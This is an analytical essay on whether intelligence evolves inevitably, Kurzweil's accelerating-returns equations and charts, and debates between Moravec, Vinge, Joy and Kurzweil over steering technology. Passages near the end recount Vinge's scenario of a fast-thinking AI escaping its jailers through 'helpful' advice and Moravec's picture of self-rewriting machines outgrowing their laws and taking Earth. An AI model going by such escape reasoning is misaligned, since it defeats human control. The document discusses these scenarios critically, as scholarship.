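Moravec described his parallel with evolution as "loose", but he later tried to measure it. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he compared the largest nervous systems of each period with the memory of large computers. Early fish had perhaps 100,000 neurons about 470 million years ago, and computers had 100,000 bits of memory by 1955. Apes had brains of about twenty billion neurons 30 million years ago, and some personal computers had tens of billions of bits by 2000. Computers had therefore covered roughly the same range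 in 45 years as brains had in 440 million, about ten million times as fast.

A neuron is much more complicated than a bit, and Moravec admitted that matching one to the other was arbitrary. The match does not affect his estimate of the relative speeds, but it does not show that memory and intelligence grow together. He also selected the largest nervous system of each period, and he accepted that new designs are as likely to be simpler as more complex. He wrote that the maximum rises because the simple end is crowded, while there is always room for something slightly more complex. This is close to Gould's explanation of the left wall.

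These objections do not refute Moravec's engineering plan. He wanted roboticists to add a few abilities at a time and sell useful robots at every stage, so that each generation would pay for research on the next. Animals can help with such a plan even if they do not form a ladder. For example, ants show how much a very small brain can do, and the way they get lost when a scent trail breaks shows what such a brain may do badly. But engineers can skip or reorder stages, as they did with language, so the history of animals cannot be used to predict when robots will reach each stage.

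### Gould's accidents

Moravec's series also follows only the branch that led to humans. In hindsight, each stage on that branch led to the next, even if most other branches led nowhere near intelligence. Gould warned about this in *Wonderful Life* (1989), where he imagined replaying the tape of life. Dan Falk's essay *last hominid standing* (2015) quotes Gould's remark that small early quirks can make one future "seem inevitable in retrospect".

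Gould thought chance had decided which Burgess Shale animals left descendants. If ten of a hundred designs survive, there are more than 17 trillion possible sets of survivors. One of the animals was *Pikaia*, a small eel-like relative of the vertebrates, and Gould suggested there might have been no fish, frogs or people if it had died out. He also thought humans owed their existence to the fish whose fins happened to be suitable for evolving into legs, and to the asteroid that killed the large dinosaurs. In *The Rise and Near Extinction of Early Primates*, the anthropologist DeVore imagined an even smaller accident, in which an ancient fish swims up the south fork of an estuary instead of the north fork and humans never evolve.

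Palaeontologists have since found other early relatives of the vertebrates in older rocks in China, so the group probably did not depend on *Pikaia*. The asteroid is a better example, because mammals had lived alongside dinosaurs for well over 100 million years and had mostly stayed small. But a different history might still have produced some other intelligent animal.

The philosopher John Beatty has pointed out that contingency can mean either that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, because mutations happen at random, or that the outcome depends on where a lineage started. Lenski, who later worked on Avida, began an experiment in 1988 that showed both. He founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor and gave them a little glucose each day. All twelve came to grow faster on it. After more than 30,000 generations, one also became able to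 feed on citrate, another chemical in the flasks.

His colleague Zachary Blount then reran the experiment from bacteria that the team had frozen along the way. The ability to use citrate evolved again, but only in bacteria from after about generation 20,000, which suggests that it depended on an earlier mutation. An experiment with bacteria can't show whether human intelligence is more like this unusual ability or like the easier improvement, which evolved every time.

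### Mayr and Sagan

The palaeontologist Simpson (1964) doubted in *The Nonprevalence of Humanoids* that anything like a human would evolve twice. *The non-prevalence of humanoids?* (Conway Morris, 2003) recounts that Simpson thought life was probably rare, but that the universe was so large that many planets must have it. He did not think the history of life on Earth was any guide to what had happened on them. He wrote, "If the causal chain had been different, Homo sapiens would not exist" (quoted by daviddarling.info).

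In 1995, Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan argued about whether to search for radio signals from other civilisations. In the reprinted exchange, *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (Mayr and Sagan, 1996), they agreed that life was probably common in the universe but disagreed about whether intelligence was.

Mayr estimated that as many as 50 billion species had lived on Earth, and only one had become intelligent enough to found a civilisation. Eyes, by contrast, had evolved independently dozens of times. He concluded that high intelligence either brings little advantage or is extremely hard to acquire. Brains use a lot of energy, and millions of species manage without much intelligence.

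Sagan replied that Simpson's argument applied only to creatures that looked like humans. Any animal that could build a radio telescope would count, whatever its shape, and such an animal might evolve in many ways. Each might be unlikely, but together they could make intelligence fairly likely. He thought that "it is better to be smart than to be stupid", other things being equal. Mayr answered that bacteria, fungi and plants had not become smart, as they should have if intelligence were generally better.

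Mayr was right that selection does not generally favour intelligence, because other things are rarely equal. A bacterium with a brain would be much larger and need far more food. Sagan countered that some ancient single-celled organisms had evolved intelligence, since humans are descended from them. That is true of one line of descendants, but it does not show that selection favoured intelligence in the others.

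Sagan's argument about Mayr's numbers was stronger. He argued that if Earth is typical, a planet with billions of species will produce one intelligent species in time. If 50 billion species each have a one in 50 billion chance of founding a civilisation, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. A planet can therefore be likely to produce intelligence even if any given species is very unlikely to develop it. But Sagan accepted that one planet is too few to generalise from, and concluded that people should listen for signals instead of trying to settle the matter by argument.

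### Measuring brains against bodies

Sagan also believed that the fossil record showed an overall trend toward intelligence. The best-known evidence came from the psychologist Harry Jerison, who compared brain sizes in living and fossil animals in *Evolution of the Brain and Intelligence* (1973). Larger animals usually have larger brains, so Jerison divided an animal's brain weight by the weight he would expect for a mammal of its size. With both weights in grams, his encephalisation quotient, or EQ, is:

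EQ = brain weight / (0.12 × body weight^⅔)

A mammal weighing 65 kilograms should have a brain of about 194 grams. A human brain of 1,350 grams therefore gives an EQ of about 7. Chimpanzees score about 2.5, and an average mammal scores 1.

Jerison measured casts of the insides of fossil skulls and found that both hoofed mammals and the carnivores that hunted them had evolved larger brains for their size over about the last 60 million years. An arms race might produce this pattern. The increase was not general, however, because living fish and reptiles have brains about as small for their bodies as their ancient relatives had.

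Relative brain size didn't increase steadily among mammals either. In 2022 Ornella Bertrand and colleagues reported that mammals' brains became smaller relative to their bodies after the large dinosaurs died out, because their bodies grew faster than their brains. Relative brain size didn't rise until about ten million years later. The encephalization quotient (EQ) is also an imperfect measure of intelligence, since capuchin monkeys score higher than gorillas.

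The choice of trait matters too. The astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver has suggested that elephants could compare animals by nose length and find a trend that led to elephants. Large brains are more widely useful than trunks, but people have an obvious reason to choose a measure on which they come first.

### Two ways to build a clever brain

Conway Morris argued that intelligence was likely to evolve because of convergence, the independent evolution of similar traits. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes with a lens and a retina, although their last common ancestor had at most very simple eyes. Like humans, ants wage war, and some grow their own food, in their case fungus. If the same solutions keep evolving, he argued, then something like humans would probably have evolved even if our own ancestors had died out. But he thought that planets as suitable as Earth might be extremely rare,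 and subtitled his book *Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*.

Recent studies of birds have strengthened the part of this case about brains. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found that some parrots have more neurons in their forebrains than monkeys with much larger brains. This is also a reason to distrust Moravec's method of estimating computing power by weight. In a February 2025 paper in *Science*, Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues traced the development of brain circuits in chicks, geckos and mice. Birds and mammals have similar circuits for processing what they see and hear, but the neurons form in different parts of the embryo's brain and at different times. The researchers concluded that birds and mammals had evolved these circuits separately.

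In a companion study, Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues compared the types of cells. Some inhibitory neurons had changed little since birds and mammals separated, while many excitatory neurons had become quite different. So birds and mammals had built their circuits partly from the same inherited cells. Octopuses are a more independent case, because the last ancestor they shared with vertebrates was probably a small worm-like animal.

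Convergence is limited as evidence, though, because biologists notice when a trait evolves several times but find it much harder to count the lineages that faced the same problem and never evolved it. On Madagascar, a lemur called the aye-aye finds grubs in wood by tapping with a long, thin finger, much as a woodpecker does with its beak, but most animals that live in trees don't find food this way.

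No crow or octopus has come close to building a radio telescope. *Evolution of Man and Its Implications for General Principles*, a chapter in a NASA collection, distinguished intelligence, which might evolve elsewhere much as it did on Earth, from cognition, which might be quite rare. In a reply to a columnist, quoted in Scientific American, Dawkins wrote that humanoids evolved only once on Earth, which counts against their being inevitable, but that they could still be more common than once per universe.

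### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter tried to estimate the odds of intelligence evolving from timing alone. Humans appeared about five billion years after the Earth formed, and the Sun will shine steadily for about ten billion years in all. Carter saw no reason why the pace of evolution should match the Sun's lifetime. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, he argued, people should have found themselves on a much younger Earth. He concluded that it probably takes far longer than ten billion years on average, so most planets never produce it and the few that do usually produce it late.

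Carter thought that evolution had been held up by a few hard steps. His later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines these as steps "against the odds within the allowed time". The chance of completing n equally hard steps in time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. With five such steps, a planet with half as much time would have 1/2⁵, or one thirty-second, of the chance.

The geobiologist Daniel Mills and three colleagues disputed this reasoning in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024), which *Science Advances* published in 2025. They examined five popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, and they are spaced fairly evenly, about 840 million years apart on average. Both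 observations fit Carter's model, but Mills and colleagues argued that neither requires it.

An evolutionary event may look unique because the descendants of similar events have died out. For example, the chloroplasts of plants come from bacteria that an ancestor of plants took in more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about them.

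The first success can also prevent a second. Once bacteria that released oxygen had spread, they may have outcompeted any others that were beginning to evolve the same ability. Humans may likewise have outcompeted Neanderthals, although researchers still disagree about why Neanderthals died out. If an event prevented its own recurrence, the fact that it happened only once is little evidence of how likely it was.

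Carter had found it hard to think of anything that could have delayed intelligent life, but Mills and colleagues also suggested a cause, which was that early Earth had almost no oxygen in its air. They estimated that people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and that an open fire needs about 88 per cent. Oxygen did not stay above these levels until about 400 million years ago, roughly 91 per cent of the way through Earth's history. Humans may therefore have evolved soon, in geological terms, after the planet first became habitable for them.

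Oxygen explains why humans could not have evolved earlier, but it doesn't explain why they evolved at all. Large animals had enough oxygen for about 400 million years before any known species built a fire. That is short compared with the age of the Earth, but many groups of animals evolved and died out in that time without developing technology. The rise of oxygen may also have been unlikely. Mills and colleagues proposed looking for signs of life in the air of other planets. If many Earth-like planets turn out to have plenty of oxygen, the early steps were probably not very hard. Mills and colleagues did not claim that they had disproved the hard-steps model or that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable.

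### Evolution as a guide for engineers

Moravec expected developing intelligence to be "much easier the second time around", because roboticists could study the animals that had already evolved it. Evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, might be expected to produce it too. But in a 2012 paper, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who asks how hard it was to evolve will be living on a planet where it did. The existence of humans is therefore weak evidence that intelligence is easy to produce.

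Crows and octopuses are better evidence. People could have existed and asked the question even if these animals had not become clever, so the same bias does not affect this evidence. These animals suggest that once nervous systems exist, evolution can produce a fair degree of intelligence by several routes. No separate lineage has reached human intelligence, so they support Moravec's comparison more for his first three robot generations than for his fourth.

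## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Moravec compared the history of brains with that of computers, and Kurzweil put both on one curve. In the 1990s he collected figures on how quickly information technologies were improving, as he recalled in the prologue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He used them to develop the law of accelerating returns, which he published in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Under this law, any evolutionary process speeds up exponentially because each stage produces the tools that make the next. Biological evolution is one such process, and technology is another that grew out of it and continues it.

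Rothstein (2000), in *Information Technology Symposium*, found this more startling than the book's claims about spiritual machines. If Kurzweil was right, the pace of change did not depend on any particular material or invention. Rothstein thought this would change how people think about technology if someone could formalise it. Kurzweil tried the following year.

### Tools for the next stage

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) gave several examples of one stage helping the next. DNA let life keep an accurate record of what had worked. Once animals had settled on their basic body plans, evolution could develop organs such as the brain more quickly. Engineers now use computers to design faster computers. In *What's Your Law?*, Kurzweil (2004) called this "indirection": evolution created humans, and humans created technology.

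By Kurzweil's account, the first cells took billions of years to evolve, the main changes of the Cambrian period took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Evolution through DNA was then too slow to keep up the pace, and technology took over. Early inventions such as fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By the year 1000, a "paradigm shift", meaning a fundamental change of method, took a century or two, and by 2000 it took only a few years.

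Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. His figure is higher than the roughly 15,000 years that steady doubling gives because he thought the doubling was speeding up. He needed that assumption for the past as well, because if a paradigm shift took three years in 2000 and the time had halved every decade until then, one would have taken about 3,000 years in 1900.

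The argument about tools works well for engineers, who can recognize a useful new tool and choose to use it, but a lineage that becomes better at evolving does so mostly by luck. Kurzweil also wrote that evolution increases "order", which he defined as how well information fits a purpose, and in living things the purpose is survival. Mammals are no more ordered than microbes by that standard, as Gould's point about bacteria implies.

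Kurzweil thought the next paradigm shift would be to a mixture of biological and non-biological thinking. He expected most intelligence to be non-biological eventually, but he thought civilisation would remain human in a wider sense of the word. His version of machine succession is therefore closer to Minsky's than to Moravec's.

### The equations

Kurzweil's model of computing begins with two quantities. V is the computing power that a given sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power:

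V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge then grows like money at compound interest:

W = W₀ e^(c₁c₂t)

If c₁c₂ is 0.1 a year, knowledge and computing power both double about every seven years. After thirty years they are about 20 times what they were.

The history of computing did not quite fit this. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed for the money had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He therefore added N, the amount people spend on computing, and assumed that it too grows exponentially:

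N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

With this addition, the growth rate itself grows exponentially:

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

Mathematicians call this a double exponential. If the growth rate starts at 0.1 a year and doubles every decade along with spending, computing power after thirty years is about 24,000 times what it was, compared with 20 times at a constant growth rate.

The solution printed in the 2001 essay is mistaken. It simplifies to an exponential of t², in which the growth rate rises by the same amount each decade instead of doubling. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, sets the problem up as a differential equation that does lead to a double exponential. The mistake does not affect Kurzweil's forecasts, because he took them from a curve he had fitted directly to the data.

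### What the result depends on

The result depends mostly on the assumption that power is exactly proportional to knowledge. If power rose only with the square root of knowledge, then in the example with a growth rate of 0.1 it would reach 2.5 times its starting level after thirty years and keep rising in a straight line. If power rose with the square of knowledge, it would become infinite in year ten. Kurzweil called his assumption conservative, because independent improvements to a computer multiply each other's effects. But he gave no measurement of knowledge, and without one nobody can check the assumption.

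There is some evidence that progress gets harder. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that keeping up the usual doubling of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Those researchers also had far better computers. In Kurzweil's model both changes should have greatly shortened the doubling time, but it stayed at about two years.

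Spending on computing cannot outgrow the economy for ever, either. If computing took 1 per cent of the world's income, and spending on it grew by 20 per cent a year while the economy grew by 3 per cent, it would take up the whole economy in about thirty years. Kurzweil could answer that better computers would make the economy grow faster, but the equations do not include that assumption.

### The countdown chart

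Kurzweil's equations describe computing. To argue that evolution follows the same law, he relied heavily on charts of milestones, the best known of which is "Countdown to Singularity" in his 2005 book. The Singularity is his name for a coming period of change so rapid that it breaks with all earlier history. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, reports that he takes the trend as proof that the Singularity is inevitable.

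The chart includes biological milestones, such as the first mammals, and technological ones, such as printing. According to *Countdown to Singularity*, the published notes on the chart's sources, the horizontal axis gives the number of years since each event and the vertical axis gives the number of years from that event to the next. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the number of years by ten. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down toward the present.

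A straight line on such a chart is easy to get. Suppose that someone lists one event for each power of ten:

| Years ago | Years until the next event | Interval as a share of the event's age |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000,000 | 900,000,000 | 90% |
| 100,000,000 | 90,000,000 | 90% |
| 10,000,000 | 9,000,000 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 90% |

These points form a perfect line, whatever the events are. A list with one event in every century would give a flat line instead, so the chart can show that a list thins out with distance from the present, but not why. Perhaps less happened long ago, or perhaps people know and care less about what happened then. Someone writing in 1600 would probably have named several upheavals of the previous hundred years that a modern list combines into "the Reformation".

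The line also always points to the date when it was drawn. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), the journalist Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's chart, which stopped about thirty years before the book came out, and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend such a chart into the future, and that its only purpose was to show past acceleration.

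Kelly took Drum's point further in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium. He argued that someone who had drawn the chart in 1800, or when the first cities appeared, would have seen a singularity arriving in their own day. He added that an exponential curve looks nearly vertical at any point if drawn at the right scale. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) answered that he had in mind the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past from outside, and had never meant a point of infinity.

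Kurzweil could stop using the chart as a forecast and still keep his predicted date of 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument for that date and finds that it rests largely on expected computer hardware, together with a guess about how much machine computation it would take to transform society. But the history of life then plays no part in the prediction.

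### Fifteen lists and a cow

Critics also suspected Kurzweil of choosing events that fitted his trend. He responded by using lists that other people had made. Another chart in the book combines fifteen of these lists, and its points fall along much the same line.

The physicist Theodore Modis had collected these lists for his own research, and he didn't think they could support Kurzweil's argument. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) wrote that only twelve of the fifteen were independent. He had added the dates to one list himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Some of the material was weak, including an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" had dates covering the full span from the Big Bang to the twentieth century.

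Modis had sorted 302 entries into 28 clusters and given each an average date. The interval to the next cluster ranges from about 35 to 90 per cent of the cluster's age, and averages about half. This is close to the pattern in the invented list above, though the fraction is smaller here. Independent lists protect against one man's choices but not against a bias that all the compilers share, and nearly all of these compilers viewed the past from the end of the twentieth century.

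Modis himself suggested there might have been no acceleration. He wrote that people remember fewer events the further back they look, and that this alone could explain the pattern. A woman had told him he should have included Facebook, which she thought was as important as the Internet, but he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years.

A related problem is that his measure of change rises, by definition, whenever the milestones on a list get closer together. He defined the importance of a milestone as the change it introduced multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all 28 were about equally important. A milestone followed by a 50-year gap therefore counts as introducing twice as much change as one followed by a 100-year gap.

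Still, the milestones allowed Modis to compare two forecasts. If change was growing exponentially, the next milestones were due in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and by 2022 they would arrive every six days. If change was following an S-shaped curve that had already begun to level off, the next was due in about 2033. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, a later update with slightly different dates, Modis reported that none of the three milestones in the exponential forecast had appeared. Others might count gene editing or large language models. Without an agreed definition of a milestone, the test cannot settle much, although milestones have clearly not been arriving every six days.

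The biologist PZ Myers objected to the lineage Kurzweil chose for his chart, which goes from mammals to primates to humans. *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011) quotes Myers's reply that the ancestors of cows passed similar milestones, and Myers asked whether cows were also on course for the Singularity. The first mammals lived more than 200 million years ago, the first even-toed hoofed mammals about 55 million, the first members of the cattle family about 20 million, the aurochs about 2 million and the first domestic cattle about 10,000. These intervals shrink at least as fast as the human ones.

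### Computing up to 2026

The growth of computing is much better evidence, because calculations per second can be counted without deciding which ones matter. Kurzweil fitted this curve to his twentieth-century machines, where C is the number of calculations a second that $1,000 buys:

C = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil's formula gives one calculation every 28 hours for 1900, about one a second for 1950, and about 2.5 billion a second for 2000. Because the numbers 6, 3.4 and 11 were chosen to match past data, only the formula's forecasts can test it.

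Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs 20 quadrillion calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, working 200 times a second. He expected supercomputers to reach this speed by 2010, and they did so in 2012 or 2013. He expected $1,000 to buy the same speed in about 2023, but Nvidia's Jetson robot computer of 2025 performs roughly one quadrillion operations a second for $1,000 in 2001 dollars, about a twentieth of what he had forecast for two years earlier.

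The curve reaches one quadrillion in about 2020, so computing was some five years behind. The gap in power is growing, however, because the curve now more than doubles every year. It reaches about 50 quadrillion in 2025 and 110 quadrillion in 2026, roughly a hundred times what the Jetson offers. Kurzweil had become more cautious by 2005. AI Impacts notes that in his book of that year he expected 100 quadrillion in the early 2030s.

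Longer studies also show fast growth without the steady acceleration. In 2007 the economist William Nordhaus traced the cost of computing back to the nineteenth century and found that progress was modest until about the Second World War and far quicker afterward. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu examined 470 graphics processors sold between 2006 and 2021. They found that computing power per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, while Kurzweil's curve had it doubling about every year. The Jetson outperforms this slower trend partly because it uses numbers only four bits long, which engineers cannot shorten much further.

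### S-curves and their successors

Kurzweil knew that no single technology improves forever. He described computing as a series of five technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each followed an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and a new technology took over as the old one neared its limit. He expected transistors on flat chips to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next.

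Modis replied that a chain of S-curves can itself follow a larger one. The simplest S-curve has the equation

X = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, α sets the steepness and t₀ is the midpoint. Early on it is almost identical to an exponential. By the time it has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15 per cent higher. The total amount of oil produced in the United States fitted an exponential well from 1859 to 1951, and then fell away from it.

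This is a good reason not to trust an exponential curve just because it fits the data, but it doesn't show where growth will level off. In 2012, Modis thought the number of transistors on a chip would grow less than eightfold before levelling off. Nvidia's largest chip had about 7 billion transistors that year and 80 billion ten years later.

A technology that reaches its limits does not always get a successor. Kurzweil wrote that his law applied to all technology, although he thought it easiest to measure in information technology. Passenger aircraft became several times faster between the 1920s and the 1960s, when jets replaced propellers. Supersonic airliners were the obvious next step, but Concorde was expensive and noisy and stopped flying in 2003. Most airliners today are no faster than those of 1960. The cost of reading DNA, however, has fallen even faster than the cost of computing.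 Whether a technology keeps accelerating seems to depend on its physical limits and what its customers want, and a general law of evolution does not help much to predict which ones will.

### From computing power to minds

Even perfectly accurate forecasts of computing power would not establish that machines will think. Kurzweil accepted this in 2001, calling the hardware "necessary but not sufficient". He thought the most promising way to get the software was to copy the brain, using robots the size of blood cells that would scan it from inside by 2030.

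Myers attacked this part of the forecast too, accusing Kurzweil of treating the genome as a plan of the brain, when it is more like a set of tools that cells use as they respond to one another during development. In a reply quoted by Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers*, Kurzweil denied having said this and said he expected brain research to draw on many kinds of evidence, from single neurons to whole circuits.

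Nobody has yet built a thinking machine by copying a brain in this way. Kurzweil also suggested an easier method, in which computers would learn to read by the 2010s and then work through all the world's books, magazines and journals. Language models came fairly close to this in the early 2020s. They needed enormous computing power, so the trend he studied did matter, but they also needed a large supply of human writing and new training methods, which his curve did not measure.

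## Inevitability and steering: Moravec, Vinge, Joy and Kurzweil

If technology follows a law, as Kurzweil argued, people may be unable to change where it leads. This is the inevitability claim, that machines will replace humans whatever people do. Moravec sometimes made the claim outright, but at other times he drew up detailed plans for controlling the machines, which would have little point if the claim were true.

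### Mosquitoes and a boulder

In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for *Wired*, the science fiction writer Charles Platt asked Moravec whether his work was manipulative. Moravec answered that people like him might have a little influence, but were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". He said progress is inflicted on people in the same way as natural evolution. When Platt asked about the rights of people who did not like this progress, Moravec said they would get used to it.

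Moments later he described the same future as a series of purchases. People could choose whether to buy a housecleaning robot, then whether to upgrade to one that learned, and later to one that claimed to be conscious. Moravec expected them to want every upgrade, but someone who can decline to buy a robot is not in the same position as someone in the path of a boulder. He also told Platt that his projection was at least 50 per cent probable, which leaves a substantial chance of a different outcome.

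By contrast, *Mind Children* had ended by allowing humans some choice. Dawkins had compared natural selection to a blind watchmaker, and Moravec wrote that humans had gained partial sight and could "guide the watchmaker's hand". He wanted them to guide it toward still better foresight, which to him meant more intelligent machines. Even here, he was not proposing that people steer away from machine succession.

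### Rules for robot companies

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec expected companies without human staff to produce nearly everything by the middle of the twenty-first century, and he suggested several ways for people to keep control of these companies.

Governments would tax the companies and pay the money out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. Only humans would vote, so they would set the taxes. Each company's software would contain something like the whole of corporate law, including human rights and limits on monopoly, and the company would want to obey it. Other companies would withhold services from any company that broke the law, or use force against it, and any company that grew too large would have to split up.

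Moravec also proposed that people who wanted to turn themselves into powerful robots should have to give up their legal standing as humans, including the right to live on Earth, in return for enough money to set up a home in space.

Moravec acknowledged some weaknesses in his plan. Companies would find creative interpretations of their built-in laws, so people would need time to adjust the wording. Communities that taxed too heavily would drive companies away. Companies would also study their customers closely enough to manage them with subtle nudges, as adults redirect toddlers. Moravec did not explain why companies wouldn't nudge voters the same way, though his plan depends on voters making up their own minds.

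The controls would also weaken beyond Earth. If a company failed, its research division in space might survive without customers, taxes or supervision, and could then rewrite itself until the old laws hardly mattered. Moravec told Platt that such machines would eventually want the Earth as well, and that humanity would not last long afterwards.

Moravec's two positions therefore differ less than they seem to. He thought people could decide how long and how comfortably they lived alongside intelligent machines, but not which would inherit the solar system. When Platt called the arrangement unstable, Moravec agreed and said "everything will depend on the way in which we create it".

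### Vinge's avalanche

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave a fuller argument for inevitability in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He expected that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon afterwards.

Vinge acknowledged that superhuman intelligence might be impossible. Single neurons might do far more computing than most researchers believed, in which case the computers of the day could be ten billion times too weak, and progress might level off before they caught up. But if superhuman intelligence was possible, he wrote, it would happen, even if every government understood the threat and feared it. He argued that because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, outlawing it would only ensure that someone else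 got it first.

He also doubted that people could keep such a machine locked up. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. Each of their days would give the prisoner about 2,700 years to devise helpful advice that also led to an escape. Built-in rules like Moravec's would not work either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and competition would favour machines without them.

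Yet Vinge, like Farmer and Belin, thought people could influence how the new era began. He wrote that even the largest avalanche starts with something small, though people may not know which push would help. He recommended more work on intelligence amplification, tools that make people smarter, so that humans might become their own successors. Among other projects, he suggested letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments.

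However, if competition removes any rule that makes a machine less capable, it may also remove a helpful starting condition. The world chess champion Garry Kasparov began promoting games between human-computer teams in 1998, and for some years the best teams were stronger than any person or program alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. A safer way of building machines will last only if it stays competitive or someone enforces it, and Vinge argued that enforcement would fail.

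### Joy's proposal and Kurzweil's answer

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 and came away alarmed. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules) shared a danger because their products could copy themselves. One robot could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Small groups might also be able to make such products with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large factories that nuclear weapons had required.

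Joy considered escape into space, but most of humanity would stay behind. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler had proposed a shield of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous ones, much as an immune system does, but Joy feared that it might attack living things by mistake. He saw only one realistic option, which he called relinquishment, in which people would limit the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

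This would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, and Joy expected companies to resist them to protect their secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if they would suffer greatly for it.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with Joy about the dangers and said he often defended Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible. But he objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology was "simply the inevitable result" of a trend toward smaller machines, and that giving up technological progress in a competitive world would be economic suicide. He added that millions of people with cancer and other diseases needed new treatments, and that a broad ban would drive research underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise.

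Kurzweil did favour "fine-grained" relinquishment. For example, engineers could agree never to build machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment. They could also require each machine to fetch its copying instructions from a secure central computer, so that a stray machine could not multiply. He was reassured by the experience with computer viruses, which he thought did less than a thousandth as much harm as computers and networks did good. The comparison is weaker than he suggested, because people have had thousands of chances to improve their defences against viruses, and an artificial plague might allow only one.

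Kurzweil said that he and Joy disagreed about how broad relinquishment should be, which suggests that both believed people could steer technology.

### Four grounds for inevitability

Kurzweil's reply contains four different grounds for saying that nobody can stop a technology.

| Ground | Why the technology arrives | What could change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Law of nature | A process that does not depend on human choices produces it | Nothing that people do |
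| Rivalry | Each competitor gains by going ahead, whatever the others do | Penalties, payments or a less valuable prize |
| Consumer demand | People want to buy it | Substitutes, prices, rules on sales or different tastes |
| Failure to coordinate | Competitors would stop if they trusted each other to stop | Inspections, treaties or commitments that others can check |

Steering would be pointless only if a law of nature made the replacement of humans by machines inevitable. The other grounds for calling it inevitable describe things that people do for reasons, and those reasons can change. Changing them may be very hard, but that does not make it impossible or mean that people should act as if it were.

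Rivalry and failure to coordinate are easy to confuse. Suppose that two companies must each decide whether to build a dangerous machine. The numbers show how good each outcome is for a company:

| Outcome | Under rivalry | Under a failure to coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| It builds, the other stops | 4 | 3 |
| Both stop | 3 | 4 |
| Both build | 2 | 2 |
| It stops, the other builds | 1 | 1 |

Under rivalry, a company does better by building, whether or not the other builds. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other stops, and 2 instead of 1 if the other builds. Trust doesn't change this, but a fine of more than 1 for building would make stopping the better choice in both cases.

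Under a failure to coordinate, the choice depends on what each company expects. If a company thinks the other will stop with probability p, it should stop when:

4p + 1(1 − p) > 3p + 2(1 − p)

This is true whenever p is greater than one half, so a company that thinks the other will probably build should build as well. If both companies have heard that nobody will ever stop, both will build. Events will then seem to confirm the inevitability claim, though the claim itself may have helped to cause them.

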